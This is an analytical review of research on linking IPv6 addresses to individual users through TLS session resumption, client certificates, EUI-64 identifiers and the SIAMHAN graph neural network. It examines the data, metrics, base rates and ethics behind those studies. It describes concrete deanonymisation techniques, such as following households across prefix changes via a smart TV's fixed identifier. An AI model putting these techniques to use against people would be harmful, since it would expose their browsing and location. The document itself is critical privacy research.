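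The researchers had no independent record of what the devices were. For one test they chose a client that they took to be an Apple device because a quarter of its 854 connections went to domains typical of Apple products. They then varied the share of informative domains among 300 of its connections. Clid matched the client to dropbox.com, which does not indicate the type of device, when the share was 20% or lower, and to apple.com when it was 25% or higher. Even in a favourable case, the tool indicated the make of the device but did not distinguish its owner from any other Apple customer on campus.

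Clid also treats each combination of seven low-level connection settings as a separate physical device. Nam and Wan argue that each combination is closely associated with one device, but the settings depend on hardware and software, so two students with the same model of laptop could easily look like one client.

### Resumed sessions

Session resumption can let an observer link connections much more reliably, because the server gives each client its own identifier. Under TLS 1.2, this was either a session ID, which is a random label for a session that the server remembers, or a ticket containing the session's encrypted keys. Both crossed the network outside the encrypted channel, when the server issued them and when the client presented them to resume the session. An observer could therefore link a client's old address to its new one even if the client presented the ticket only once.

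Under TLS 1.3, a passive observer can use this route only if the client reuses a ticket. But the older version remained common for some time. In Anderson and McGrew's data from May 2020, only 35% of TLS sessions signalled support for TLS 1.3.

The website that issued the ticket can still recognise it under either version. *Tracking Users across the Web via TLS Session Resumption* (Sy et al., 2018) investigated how long a site could follow someone this way. A browser keeps a ticket for a limited time, but the site can issue a new one at every visit. Tracking can therefore continue until the user stays away for longer than the browser's limit or restarts the browser, which clears its stored tickets.

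The researchers tested 48 browsers. Three designed for privacy, including Tor Browser, didn't resume sessions at all. Two-thirds of the 48 kept identifiers for an hour at most, but the desktop versions of Firefox and Safari kept them for at least a day, the longest period tested. A company whose content appeared on two websites could recognise 41 of the browsers from one site to the other. These were 2018 versions, so the figures do not describe today's browsers.

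Sy and colleagues used the same Regensburg log as Herrmann and colleagues to measure how often people return to a site. For each student, they found the site with the longest unbroken chain of visits. If browsers kept tickets for 24 hours, that site could track the average student for eight days, but only 1.3% of students for the log's full two months. With a limit of seven days, the recommended maximum in TLS 1.3, that share rose to 65%. Chains also became noticeably longer once the limit exceeded about seven hours, which the researchers suggest is long enough to cover a night's sleep.

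These figures come from simulations based on people's habits, not from observing a site doing this. Sy and colleagues assumed that every DNS lookup led to a TLS connection and that nobody restarted their browser, and both assumptions lengthen the chains. On the other hand, the log dates from 2010 and contains little traffic from phones, where browsers often stay open for days.

Most website operators did not seem interested in long chains. More than 80% of the sites that offered tickets suggested a lifetime of ten minutes or less, while Google suggested 28 hours and Facebook 48. Sy and colleagues caution that these longer lifetimes don't show that either company used tickets for tracking, because they also reduce server load.

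### Client certificates

Some services ask the client to prove its identity with a certificate. The client sends this certificate unencrypted under TLS 1.2, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it. Since each certificate is unique, a passive observer of TLS 1.2 connections could recognise the client wherever it connected, as Sy and colleagues report from earlier work by Wachs and colleagues. A certificate can last much longer than a ticket, and restarting the browser doesn't remove it. Few websites use client certificates because they are complicated to manage, so this method could not track most people's browsing.

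### Homes that can be followed when their prefix changes

IPv6 addresses can contain an identifier that is even easier to compare. In the original scheme, called EUI-64, a device builds the last part of its address from its MAC address, the hardware number of its network interface. It inserts a fixed value in the middle of that number and usually changes one bit. Anyone who sees the address can reverse these steps to recover the MAC address, whose first half usually indicates the manufacturer. Rye, Martin and Beverly (2019) warned in *EUI-64 Considered Harmful* that the average user would find such an address difficult to change.

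Computers and phones now mostly use temporary addresses, and some internet providers also regularly give each customer a new prefix. With both protections in place, no part of a laptop's address stays the same for long. Two studies found that another device in the home can undermine both protections.

Rye, Beverly and claffy (2021), in *Follow the Scent*, found that many home routers still had EUI-64 addresses. A router typically responds with an error message when someone sends a packet to a non-existent address in the home network behind it. The message comes from the router's own address, which contains the fixed identifier. This method is active, so the tracker has to send packets, but can do so from anywhere on the internet.

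Over 44 days in 2020, the researchers found nine million router identifiers spread across 110 million addresses. They had selected about 100 networks in 25 countries that seemed to change their customers' prefixes, though closer measurement confirmed this for only about half of them. They then tried to follow ten routers whose prefixes changed during a week, and found six to eight of them each day. Ten other routers, chosen without that condition, were easier to follow, but half of those kept the same prefix all week. The samples are too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the method works on real networks.

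The study also found that a hardware number does not always belong to only one device. About 10,000 identifiers appeared in more than one network. Some belonged to customers who had apparently changed provider, but others appeared on different continents on the same day, probably because a manufacturer had reused a number. Rye and colleagues reported the problem to one manufacturer, whose products accounted for about two million of the identifiers, and it agreed to stop using EUI-64 addresses in its next software release.

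Replacing the router's address is not enough if something else in the home still has a fixed identifier. Saidi, Gasser and Smaragdakis (2022), in *One Bad Apple Can Spoil Your IPv6 Privacy*, give the example of a home with a laptop and a smart TV:

| Day | Device | Prefix | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | TV | P1 | T |
| Monday | Laptop | P1 | random |
| Tuesday | TV | P2 | T |
| Tuesday | Laptop | P2 | a new random one |

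The laptop's two addresses have nothing in common, but the TV's identifier, T, appears under both prefixes, which shows that P1 and P2 belonged to the same home. The laptop was in that home on both days, so an observer can attribute its traffic to the same household. The observer only has to see traffic from both devices and doesn't have to send any packets.

Saidi and colleagues measured how common this situation was at a European provider with more than 15 million lines, which changed its customers' prefixes every 24 hours by default. They analysed traffic records from one day in July 2021 and confirmed the results with a second day in November. About 19% of the prefixes contained a household device with an EUI-64 address. More than 90% of the homes with both kinds of device had only one or two that used EUI-64. Devices from manufacturers that made only internet-connected appliances accounted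 for the largest share of affected prefixes, and most of those prefixes contained an entertainment device such as a smart TV or streaming box.

An internet provider already knows which customer has which prefix, so the finding matters more for outsiders. A large content company can make the link if the TV and the laptop both contact its servers. Saidi and colleagues found this was possible for about two million prefixes, or 17% of the total. Loading an advertisement from the company's servers would be enough, even if the users never logged in or visited its website. The 17% is the share of homes a company could have followed, and the researchers did not trace any household over a longer period.

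Both methods identify a home. If two people there have laptops with temporary addresses, the TV's identifier doesn't show which of them was online.

### Random hardware addresses

In *WikIPedia*, Rye and Levin (2025) found that EUI-64 addresses have become more common again on personal devices. They studied 19.3 million IPv6 addresses from 2003 to 2024, which Wikipedia and its sister sites had published when people edited pages without logging in. EUI-64 addresses peaked at about 15% of the IPv6 addresses seen in a week. Their share was below 1% between 2017 and 2023, but had risen to nearly 3% by December 2024.

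The sample includes only people who edit without an account, and few of them are from countries that block Wikipedia, such as China. It is therefore better evidence of change over time than of the share among all internet users.

The new addresses only partly bring back the old problem. Of the hardware numbers that Rye and Levin recovered, 56% did not belong to any registered manufacturer. The researchers suggest that many of these are random numbers, which phones now often use in place of their real ones to protect their owners' privacy. Android and iOS generate a separate random number for most Wi-Fi networks and keep using it there.

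If the number is random, the address no longer reveals the phone's manufacturer. If the phone also uses a different number on each network, an observer can't use it to follow the owner from home to a café. But the phone keeps the same number at home, and if it builds its IPv6 address from that number, the back part of the address stays the same from day to day. When the provider changes the prefix, that part reappears under the new one, as the TV's did. An observer can then easily follow the phone at home, and the phone may expose other devices there in the same way. To prevent this, the phone would have to change its random number regularly or use temporary addresses.

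### What a learned model would have to add

An observer cannot use exact identifiers to link Anna's addresses in the student residence. All the rooms share one prefix, so the observer learns nothing specific to her from a neighbour's TV. Her laptop uses temporary addresses, presents each TLS 1.3 ticket only once, and has the same browser fingerprint as many others in the building. To link her Monday address to her Tuesday address, the observer has to rely on which servers she contacted and when.

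A learned model would have to distinguish her from neighbours with similar software and habits. To follow her to another network, such as a library's, it would also have to recognise her without data from any device she left at home. The model adds nothing when two addresses share a ticket or a hardware-based identifier, because an observer can link them by direct comparison. A fair test should therefore report results separately for pairs of addresses that share no such identifier.

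## The study that combined the signals in one learned model

Cui and five colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SIAMHAN at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. The model compares several kinds of trace left by two IPv6 addresses and predicts whether the addresses belong to the same user. In the researchers' own test, it correctly classified about 93% of address pairs, while four simpler methods that each used one kind of trace correctly classified about 69% to 80%.

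Earlier methods compared either addresses or traffic. SIAMHAN uses both, and it was designed to work on users who were not in its training data.

### What goes into the model

The observer's records for each client address become a graph, a set of items with links between them. The table shows what a graph contained on average after a month of observation.

| Kind of item | Contents | Average number per client address |
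|---|---|---|
| Client | The client's own IPv6 address | 1 |
| Servers | The address of each server the client contacted over TLS | 5.4 |
| Client settings | Two version numbers, the cipher list and the compression methods from the ClientHello | 3.8 |
| Server properties | The server name, the settings the server chose, three certificate fields, the date of the first connection and the number of connections | 41.3 |

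Each graph links the client to its servers and its own settings, and each server to its properties. The server name counts as a property of the server, although the client sends it. If someone uses two browsers, their graph may contain two cipher lists. Some graphs lack items because the recording missed part of a handshake.

A graph keeps information that a simple list of sites would leave out. If Anna's laptop connects 40 times to a library's server and once to an advertising server, the graph stores each count with that server's name and certificate.

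The model receives no packet sizes or precise timings. It also doesn't receive the list of TLS extensions, so Chrome's shuffling of that list, introduced in 2023, would not have affected its inputs. But it receives the full client address, including the part that identifies the device. If that part stays the same when the prefix changes, the model can use it as evidence that the traffic comes from the same user.

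### From two graphs to one distance

SIAMHAN stands for Siamese Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network. "Heterogeneous" means that the graph contains different kinds of items, and "attention" is a way of giving some items more weight than others.

The model first updates each item by mixing in information from the items linked to it. Anna's client item, for example, absorbs information about the servers she contacted. Some of those servers say more about her than others, so the model gives each one a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

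αᵥ = exp(eᵥ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Here eᵥ is the score of item v, αᵥ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the linked items. If three servers score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the result comes from the first server. The model learns during training how to assign the scores.

The model does this separately for each type of link, then weights the types against one another, so it can rely more on a client's settings than on its servers, or the reverse. Finally, it weights all the items in the graph and adds them up, which reduces the graph to one list of numbers.

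"Siamese" means that the model processes both graphs in exactly the same way, so any difference between the two lists comes from the graphs. It then measures the distance between the lists:

D = ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the lists for the two addresses. Suppose that each list had only two numbers, and that Anna's addresses A and B produced (1, 4) and (2, 4), while Ben's address C produced (5, 1). The distance from A to B would be 1, and the distance from A to C would be 5. With a threshold of 3, the model would link A to B but not to C.

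Training uses pairs already labelled as same-user or different-user, and adjusts the model until same-user pairs tend to lie close together and different-user pairs far apart. The model learns which similarities matter rather than storing a profile of each person, so it can judge whether two addresses share a user even when their users were absent from the training data.

Cui and colleagues illustrate the weights with one pair of addresses. One address had contacted two servers and the other four, with one server in common. The model gave high weights to the shared server and the client address. Among the client settings, the cipher list mattered most because the others are usually the same for everyone. Overall, the model gave the client's address and settings more weight than anything about the servers.

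The example is not very impressive, because both addresses ended in the same device identifier and an observer could have linked them at a glance. The weights are also hard to interpret. The researchers treat a high weight as a sign that the two graphs match, but their published formulas calculate each graph's weights from that graph alone. A high weight may therefore only mark a kind of feature that generally helped separate users in training.

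### The people and addresses in the data

The researchers recorded traffic from March to July 2018 on the China Science and Technology Network, which serves research institutions. They saw about 580,000 client addresses in the TLS traffic. To train and test the model, they needed addresses whose users they could tell apart, so they used browser cookies sent unencrypted. Only 0.5% of the addresses had exposed such cookies. The final dataset contained about 1,700 users with 2,600 addresses.

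These users had all visited at least one unencrypted site and kept the same cookie throughout the five months, so they may not be typical. The researchers compared them with unlabelled users, who had exposed no cookies, and found similar networks and popular sites. In both groups, about three-quarters of the addresses came from the research network, and the most common server names belonged to Google, Adobe and Microsoft. But Facebook accounted for 7.8% of the server names in the unlabelled group and was not on the labelled group's list of top names.

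About 64% of the labelled devices ran Windows and 24% ran Android. Adobe and Microsoft together accounted for nearly 23% of the server names. Many of those connections probably came from software updates and other background programs. Vassio and colleagues had found such traffic more useful for recognising people on a campus than the sites people chose to visit, partly because there was so much of it.

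SIAMHAN had far less data on each address than the Italian campus study had on each user. The median campus user contacted 325 domains in a single day, whereas an address in the Chinese data contacted between five and six servers in a month. Most of the Chinese addresses were in use only briefly, so their records were short.

Cui and colleagues report that 80% of users changed address at least once a month, which is difficult to reconcile with the size of the dataset. With 2,600 addresses for 1,700 users, at most 900 users could have had a second address, and at least 800 had only one for the whole period. The 80% may describe a different group, although the paper doesn't identify one.

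When users did change address, the part that identifies the local network changed in 98% of cases, which the researchers attribute to people moving between places. They also found that 23% of the addresses had a constant device identifier. They did not report separate results for the pairs in which the model could not have relied on one.

They separated the training and test data carefully. They trained the model on about 1,000 users from the first three months, checked it during development on 200 others from the fourth, and tested it on another 500 from the fifth, none of whom appeared in the training data. The test therefore resembled the position of a real observer, who would train a model on past records and later apply it to new users. However, the test users came from the same recording as the training users, and mostly from the same network.

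### The four methods used for comparison

Three of the four comparison methods use traces described in earlier sections. One compares the server addresses that two clients contacted, another the server names, and the third the settings in the ClientHello. The first two are based on methods for recognising known users. Cui and colleagues adapted them to judge pairs of unknown addresses, so the results do not show how well the original methods recognise known users.

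The remaining method, DeepCorr (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018), compares the sizes and timing of packets. It was designed to attack Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of relays. An observer who records traffic entering and leaving Tor can try to match the two ends of a connection, because a burst of packets at one end soon produces a similar burst at the other. Congestion in the relays blurs this pattern. DeepCorr is a neural network that learned from 25,000 Tor connections how the pattern typically changes on the way. With about 900 packets from each connection, it matched 96% correctly, compared with 4% for RAPTOR, an earlier system.

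Linking a user's addresses is a different problem from matching the two ends of a Tor connection. The two ends carry the same communication, but Anna's traffic on Monday and on Tuesday comes from separate communications. DeepCorr could link them only if her packets showed some personal or technical pattern that persisted from one day to the next. The SIAMHAN paper is therefore a little misleading when it calls DeepCorr the state of the art and uses it for the main comparison.

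DeepCorr is no longer the leading system for its original purpose either. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems that need much less computation. It also reports that the tested methods did considerably worse when true matches were as rare as they would be for a real observer.

### Results, and what each accuracy counts

The researchers tested all five methods on address linking, user tracking and user discovery. The table gives the accuracy for each task.

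| Method | Information compared | Linking | Tracking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAMHAN | Addresses, settings and server properties | 93.2% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepCorr | Packet sizes and timing | 80.2% | 85.5% | 60.5% |
| Client fingerprinting | ClientHello settings | 75.1% | 82.9% | 49.8% |
| Server-address profile | Server addresses | 71.1% | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Server-name profile | Server names | 69.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |

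SIAMHAN did best at every task, and its lead was largest in discovery. Server names gave weak results. In other studies, researchers recognised more than 80% of people from their destination profiles, but they had hundreds of domains per person and a fixed list of candidates. With only five or six servers per address, two records of the same person may have no unusual site in common.

The three columns count different things, so comparing the figures in a row does not show that tracking was easier than linking for SIAMHAN.

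Linking accuracy is the share of all address pairs that a method judged correctly. It includes same-user pairs that the method linked and different-user pairs that it kept apart, so it depends on how many of each the test contains.

Tracking accuracy also counts pairs, but one address in each pair belongs to a known target. Most addresses checked belong to someone else, so a method that never linked anything could still score highly. SIAMHAN's 99% tracking accuracy therefore does not mean it found 99% of the targets' addresses.

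Discovery accuracy is the share of addresses, rather than pairs, that the method puts in the right group. The method takes the addresses one at a time, compares each with the groups formed so far, and adds it to the closest group or starts a new one if none is close enough. An early mistake can lead to more, because later addresses are compared with a group that already mixes two people. But many users in this dataset had only one address, so the right answer for them is a group of one.

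When the researchers set the threshold so that SIAMHAN wrongly linked 4% of different-user pairs, it linked 90% of same-user pairs. At the same false positive rate, every other method linked fewer than 40% of same-user pairs.

### Which parts of the model matter

The researchers removed or replaced one part at a time and repeated the tests to find out what each part contributed, a method called ablation.

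| Version of the model | Linking | Tracking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.2% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| No client settings | 90.2% | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| No server properties | 91.1% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| Equal weights for linked items | 68.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Equal weights for types of link | 90.6% | 94.3% | 86.5% |
| Equal weights in the final sum | 87.9% | 92.0% | 83.9% |
| Same-or-different classifier in place of a distance | 87.5% | 89.2% | 84.0% |
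| Graph network GAT | 92.2% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Graph network GraphSAGE | 90.8% | 91.3% | 84.7% |

Removing the client's settings reduced performance more than removing the server properties did in all three tasks. The settings can be very useful for ruling out a match, even though they describe a program that many people use. The dataset included Windows computers, Android phones and several other kinds of device, and two addresses with quite different cipher lists are less likely to belong to the same device. The settings would probably help less in Anna's residence if most of her neighbours had the same browser.

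The version without server properties left out server names, certificate fields, the settings that servers chose, and connection dates and counts. It still scored 91%, 95% and 86%, but it kept the server addresses, so it could still detect when two clients had contacted the same machine. The result suggests that the names and certificates added little to the other evidence, though a user's choice of destinations may still have mattered.

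Each removal reduced linking accuracy by only a few percentage points, probably because the different kinds of trace overlap. For example, a server's address often indicates its name, and an app may have both typical settings and typical servers. No ablation removed the client address or all the server information. The closest test was one of the obfuscation experiments, in which random client addresses reduced accuracy by more than either removal did.

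How the model handled the graph mattered more than any single kind of trace. When the researchers made it weight all linked items equally, linking accuracy fell to 68.7%, below all four comparison methods. They conclude that attention, which lets the model weight linked items differently, is essential to the task.

Their other results make that conclusion doubtful. GraphSAGE, an older type of graph network without attention, scored 90.8%. GAT, which has attention but treats all types of link alike, came within one point of SIAMHAN in linking and discovery. It seems that SIAMHAN's design depends heavily on attention, while other designs can do nearly as well without it. Most of the advantage over the four comparison methods probably came from putting the traces into a graph and learning a distance between graphs.

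The threat therefore depends less on one unusual model, since other graph networks could apparently do much the same. The ranking of these versions is less certain, because the paper gives one figure for each, from a test with about 500 users, and a gap of a point or so could be due to chance.

### How long an observer has to watch

Cui and colleagues also varied how long the observer recorded traffic before building the graphs. Less than two weeks of traffic was too little for good results. With a month of records, the model found 85% of same-user pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 10% of different-user pairs.

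Watching for longer gives the observer more addresses to compare and more information about those that last, but not necessarily a longer record for each address. A temporary address that lasts a day leaves a day's traffic, even if the observer watches for a month. Temporary addresses also expire sooner under the present standard than under the 2018 rules, so a model might have less traffic per address today.

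In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on the first month and tested it on later months. The model found more than 95% of same-user pairs at the same 10% false positive rate, however long the gap between training and testing. The paper does not explain why this is so much better than the 85% in the other experiment, which also used a month of records.

The lack of decline is compatible with the findings of Crichton and colleagues, whose browsing profiles became much less useful over two years, because the two experiments measured different things. Crichton and colleagues compared a person's recent browsing with their older browsing, so any change of habits made recognition harder. SIAMHAN compared two addresses seen in the same period, and only the model was old. The SIAMHAN experiment suggests that an observer would not have to retrain the model every few weeks, although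 five months of data limited the gap between training and testing to about four months. It provides no evidence that someone's traffic in March resembles their traffic in July.

The model's error rates also changed little when the researchers varied the number of test pairs. They take this to suggest that it would work on traffic from a large internet exchange point. Their largest test had about 200,000 pairs from one dataset. Even if error rates stay steady, the number of false links increases as the number of pairs grows.

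Computation could be another obstacle. To track a few targets, the observer has to compare each target with every other address, so the work grows in proportion to the number of addresses. For user discovery, the researchers propose comparing each address with one member of every group found so far, and they consider this amount of computation normal for a grouping method. On a real network, though, there are roughly as many groups as users, so doubling both users and addresses makes discovery take about four times as much work.

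### Research ethics

The researchers recorded real people's traffic and describe several steps they took to protect those people. They replaced the start of every address with a prefix reserved for documentation, encrypted the cookies and gave users invented numbers. They say they kept only the traffic features they needed and that the study did not disrupt the network. Their institution's ethics board approved the work.

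They also mention an "exit mechanism" for removing users' traffic, but do not explain how it worked or say whether people on the network knew about the recording. Consent is hard to obtain in such studies because a passive observer has no contact with the users. It matters more than usual here because the study aimed to test whether people could be followed despite a measure meant to protect them.

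Cui and colleagues later published their code, part of the anonymised data and a trained model. The partial release gives the users some protection, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the original training on the full dataset. They can still run the trained model, which reaches 99% in tracking and 87% in user discovery. According to the project's page, a model trained on the anonymised data performs worse, especially at discovery. Releasing a trained model also makes the attack easier for others to try, which the paper's ethics section does not discuss.

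### Follow-up work

*6RIS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the only direct follow-up to SIAMHAN identified by December 2026, and five of its eight authors had also worked on SIAMHAN. Like the earlier paper, it tries to link IPv6 addresses through TLS traffic. IEEE (2025) published it in the proceedings of a July conference on network service quality. Its full title refers to a "joint representation of interaction and sequential behavior", which suggests that the new model considers the order of a user's activity as well as the servers contacted.

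No known study has independently replicated SIAMHAN. A convincing replication would need new users whose addresses the researchers could verify, preferably on a different network and with current TLS traffic. Such data are hard to obtain. The original researchers could label only a tiny share of the addresses they saw, and they depended on unencrypted websites to do it.

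## Whether the accuracy figures hold outside the dataset

SIAMHAN's results come from about 500 test users in one recording. An observer on a real network would have to compare far more addresses and would have no cookies to check the answers against. The published error rates are enough to calculate how the larger number of addresses alone would affect the results.

### One target among 580,000 addresses

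At the threshold where SIAMHAN found 90% of same-user pairs, it also linked 4% of different-user pairs. An observer who compared one target's address with all 580,000 addresses in the recording would therefore get about

0.04 × 580,000 = 23,200

wrong matches. The table assumes that the target has exactly one other address among those compared.

| Addresses compared | Wrong matches | Chance of finding the right address | Share of matches that are right |
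|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 90% | 1 in 5 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 90% | 1 in 450 |
| 580,000 | 23,200 | 90% | 1 in 26,000 |

Even for a target with ten other addresses, only about 1 in 2,600 matches in the last row would be right.

The same error rate matters much less in a narrow inquiry. If an investigator already knows that the target is behind one of 100 addresses, for example in one office, the model cuts the list to about five. The shorter list could be useful if the investigator can check them against other records. It is not enough on its own to identify anyone, because about four of the five addresses belong to other people. The model would also return about four matches if the target had never used a second address.

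The 4% figure may be too low for an office, because it is an average over pairs from the whole dataset, and people in the same office probably have more similar software and habits than two users picked at random. In the Italian campus study by Vassio and colleagues, a person's traffic often revealed their department.

User discovery has no target, so every address is a possible match for every other. The 580,000 addresses form 168 billion pairs, and a 4% error rate would produce 6.7 billion wrong links. If every user had ten addresses, the model would find about 2.3 million correct links, or one for every 2,900 wrong ones. This calculation doesn't predict SIAMHAN's discovery accuracy on such a network, because its grouping method puts each address in the closest group instead of accepting every link. But the published 88% comes from at most 500 users, and each additional user adds a group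 that could wrongly be the closest.

Suppose the target has one other address among the 580,000, and the observer sets a stricter threshold so that at least half the matches are right. Even if the model still found 90% of same-user pairs, it would have to wrongly link no more than about one in 640,000 different-user pairs. Cui and colleagues tested about 200,000 pairs, too few to measure a rate that low.

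The area under the ROC curve leads to a similar estimate without a fixed threshold. It equals the chance that a random same-user pair lies closer together than a random different-user pair. SIAMHAN scored 0.966, compared with 0.777 to 0.826 for the four simpler methods. At that score, on average, about 3.4% of wrong addresses would look like a better match than the right one, or nearly 20,000 in 580,000. A minority of hard cases may account for much of that average, so the right address may rank much higher for many targets.

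### How many test pairs belonged to the same user

Unlike the two error rates, accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in the test:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Here p is the share of same-user pairs, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR is the false positive rate. A model that labels every pair "different" has an accuracy of 1 − p.

Cui and colleagues don't give p in the main text or the appendices. They write that they combined any two addresses into pairs, and their totals fit that description. They report 1.2 million pairs for training, 100,000 for validation and 200,000 for the final test. Pairing every address with every other in its group would produce those totals from about 1,550, 450 and 630 addresses. These add up to 2,630, almost exactly the number in the dataset.

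On this reading, the test had about 630 addresses from 500 users, so about 130 were a user's second or later address. If no user had more than two addresses, about 130 of the 200,000 possible pairs were same-user pairs. A model that labels every pair "different" would then score 99.9%, well above SIAMHAN's 93.2%. Even in the extreme case where one user had all the extra addresses, it would score about 96%.

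The reported accuracy of 93.2% suggests a different mix, with about half the pairs belonging to the same user. A true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4% give an accuracy of 93.0% for an even mix, but 96.0% if almost no pairs belong to the same user. The researchers may have calculated accuracy on a balanced sample or used another threshold. The paper leaves this unclear, so readers should rely on the error rates rather than the accuracy.

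The error rates are uncertain too. If the test had only about 130 same-user pairs, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 200,000 pairs also reuse the same 630 or so addresses, so they provide much less evidence than 200,000 independent comparisons would.

In tracking, always answering "different" would probably match or exceed SIAMHAN's 99% accuracy. Even if SIAMHAN misjudged only 1% of pairs, comparing one address with 580,000 others would produce about 5,800 errors.

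### What the cookie labels leave out

Cui and colleagues argued that the few users with cookie labels were typical, because the unlabelled users had similar networks and popular sites. However, the sites were less similar than the networks. Apple's iCloud had a 4.0% share among unlabelled users but doesn't appear in the labelled group's list of popular sites, where the smallest share is 1.2%. The unlabelled group may therefore have included a higher proportion of Apple devices.

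The more important question is whether two addresses of an unlabelled user resemble each other as much as two addresses of a labelled user do. This comparison cannot test that, because nobody knows which unlabelled addresses belong to the same user.

The labelled pairs may have been unusually easy to match. A browser returns a cookie only to the site or advertising company that set it, so two addresses could share a cookie only if both had contacted the same unencrypted service. A site's visitors often contact the same additional servers, some over TLS, so labelled same-user pairs probably shared more destinations than ordinary ones. The researchers also merged users whose cookies had appeared at the same address, so not every pair had to share a cookie directly.

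The cookie also ties both addresses to one browser. The browser's cipher list would normally be the same at both unless it was updated in between. A person's phone and laptop have separate cookies, so they would usually be labelled as two users, and a correct link between them would be counted as an error. The results therefore apply to following one browser as its address changes, which is easier than finding all of a person's devices.

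### Addresses that gave the answer away

SIAMHAN could have gained some accuracy from the 23% of addresses that had a constant device identifier. If 23% of the same-user pairs shared an identifier and SIAMHAN found all of them, it must have found about 87% of the rest to reach 90% overall. But the 23% refers to addresses, and a few people with many addresses could account for a much larger share of the pairs. If half the pairs shared an identifier, the rate for the rest would be 80%. Constant identifiers alone therefore probably don't explain the result, and the model still worked, less accurately, when the researchers gave clients random addresses. But the published rate may be too high for people who use temporary addresses, the people the attack is supposed to threaten.

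In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset but not in general. A constant identifier is a slightly unusual case because it is real evidence that two addresses belong to the same device. It becomes a shortcut when researchers use a test containing many addresses with constant identifiers to measure how well a model tracks people without them.

### One research network in 2018

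Because most of the training and test data came from one research network, the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform on a mobile network or among home customers.

The recording is also old. It ended in July 2018, a month before the TLS 1.3 standard was published. A few of the devices ran BlackBerry, Symbian or Firefox OS. The server name macromedia.com was among the most common, probably because of Flash Player, which Adobe retired at the end of 2020.

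Clients that support TLS 1.3 now have to send fixed values for compression and for one of the two version numbers that SIAMHAN used, so these inputs no longer help to distinguish modern browsers. The loss may be small, since the cipher list was already the most useful client setting. If a device now contacts more servers than in 2018, each address also leaves a longer record, which could help an observer.

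### Retests of traffic classifiers

Nobody has retested SIAMHAN on another network, but researchers have repeatedly retested models for a related task, traffic classification. These models predict which website, app or type of service produced a packet or connection. None of the retests examined address linking, so they can't show how much SIAMHAN's accuracy would fall, but they do show which weaknesses in a test can produce misleadingly good figures.

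Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five published models and one of their own on six tasks. The published models had learned general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled traffic before being trained for specific tasks. The hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet came from, using data from the same Chinese research network as SIAMHAN's. The ET-BERT model identified 97.4% of packets correctly when the researchers split packets at random between training and testing, but 28.0% when they kept all packets from a connection in the same set.

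The random division had put packets from the same connection in both the training and test data. TCP numbers the data in each direction of a connection from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar sequence numbers. A model can therefore match a test packet to a training packet from the same connection and repeat its label. When Zhao and colleagues scrambled the sequence numbers and timestamps in the test data, accuracy fell to 19.5%. Scrambling them in the training data as well brought it back up to 52.2%.

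The fall from 97.4% to 28.0% probably overstates the effect of the division, because the stricter test also used a smaller training set with equal numbers of packets per website. Some models also did well under strict conditions. One of them, netFound, reached 90.8% on the 120 websites when classifying whole connections.

Other researchers have kept the recordings, clients or servers used for testing out of the training data. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) tested their own model, FlowCon-X, on recordings of apps on a 5G network and on a month of traffic from a national backbone. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several models on three public datasets. The table gives macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight.

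| Study | Model and data | Kept separate in the stricter test | Random division | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ET-BERT, 120 websites | Connections | 0.968 | 0.215 |
| Sharma and colleagues | FlowCon-X, 5G apps | Recordings | 0.992 | 0.567 |
| Sharma and colleagues | FlowCon-X, backbone | Clients | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| Sharma and colleagues | FlowCon-X, backbone | Servers | 0.781 | 0.588 |
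| Yu and colleagues | YaTC, VPN dataset | Clients | 0.783 | 0.232 |
| Yu and colleagues | YaTC, malware dataset | Clients | 0.991 | 0.752 |

In the 5G data, each recording contained only one app, so a model could identify the app by recognising the recording. The stricter result does not measure this effect alone, because some apps had only one or two recordings. The game Roblox, for example, appeared only in the test data, so the model could not learn to identify it.

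SIAMHAN's test used new users and later traffic, so it avoided the mistake that inflated ET-BERT's result. But it did not keep servers separate, and the same Google, Adobe and Microsoft servers probably appeared in both training and testing. The model may have learned which servers help to tell users apart. That would help an observer who stays on the same network, but would be less useful on a network where people use other services.

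### Fields that reveal the label

Several of the retests measured how much a model gains from information that identifies a machine rather than describing its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method, on the main fields of each packet's header. Its macro F1 score on the 120 websites was 0.780 with IP addresses and 0.394 without them. In Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, ET-BERT scored 0.852 on whole connections from the same websites with addresses and port numbers, and 0.600 without them.

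Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both training and test data. Raising this share from zero to 100% increased accuracy by 32 to 33 percentage points when the model's input included the addresses and other identifiers, but by only about eight points when it did not.

Server addresses are shortcuts for website classifiers because a website can move to another server. Address linking assumes that a person revisits the same sites, so a shared server is part of the evidence, and removing every address from SIAMHAN's inputs would be too strict a test. The closest equivalent to the classifiers' problem is the constant device identifier in the client's own address.

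Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, similarly argue that researchers working with classifiers should examine each dataset for shortcuts instead of deleting a standard list of suspicious fields. Their tool, BiasSeeker, calculates how much more each field reveals about the label than chance would predict. A person then judges whether the strongest connections make sense. They applied it to 19 public datasets and sorted the suspicious fields into three groups: those that give away the label, those that mark a particular machine or session, and those that reflect network conditions. They note that addresses can predict labels well on a network where they stay the same, but become unreliable where they change or many users share them.

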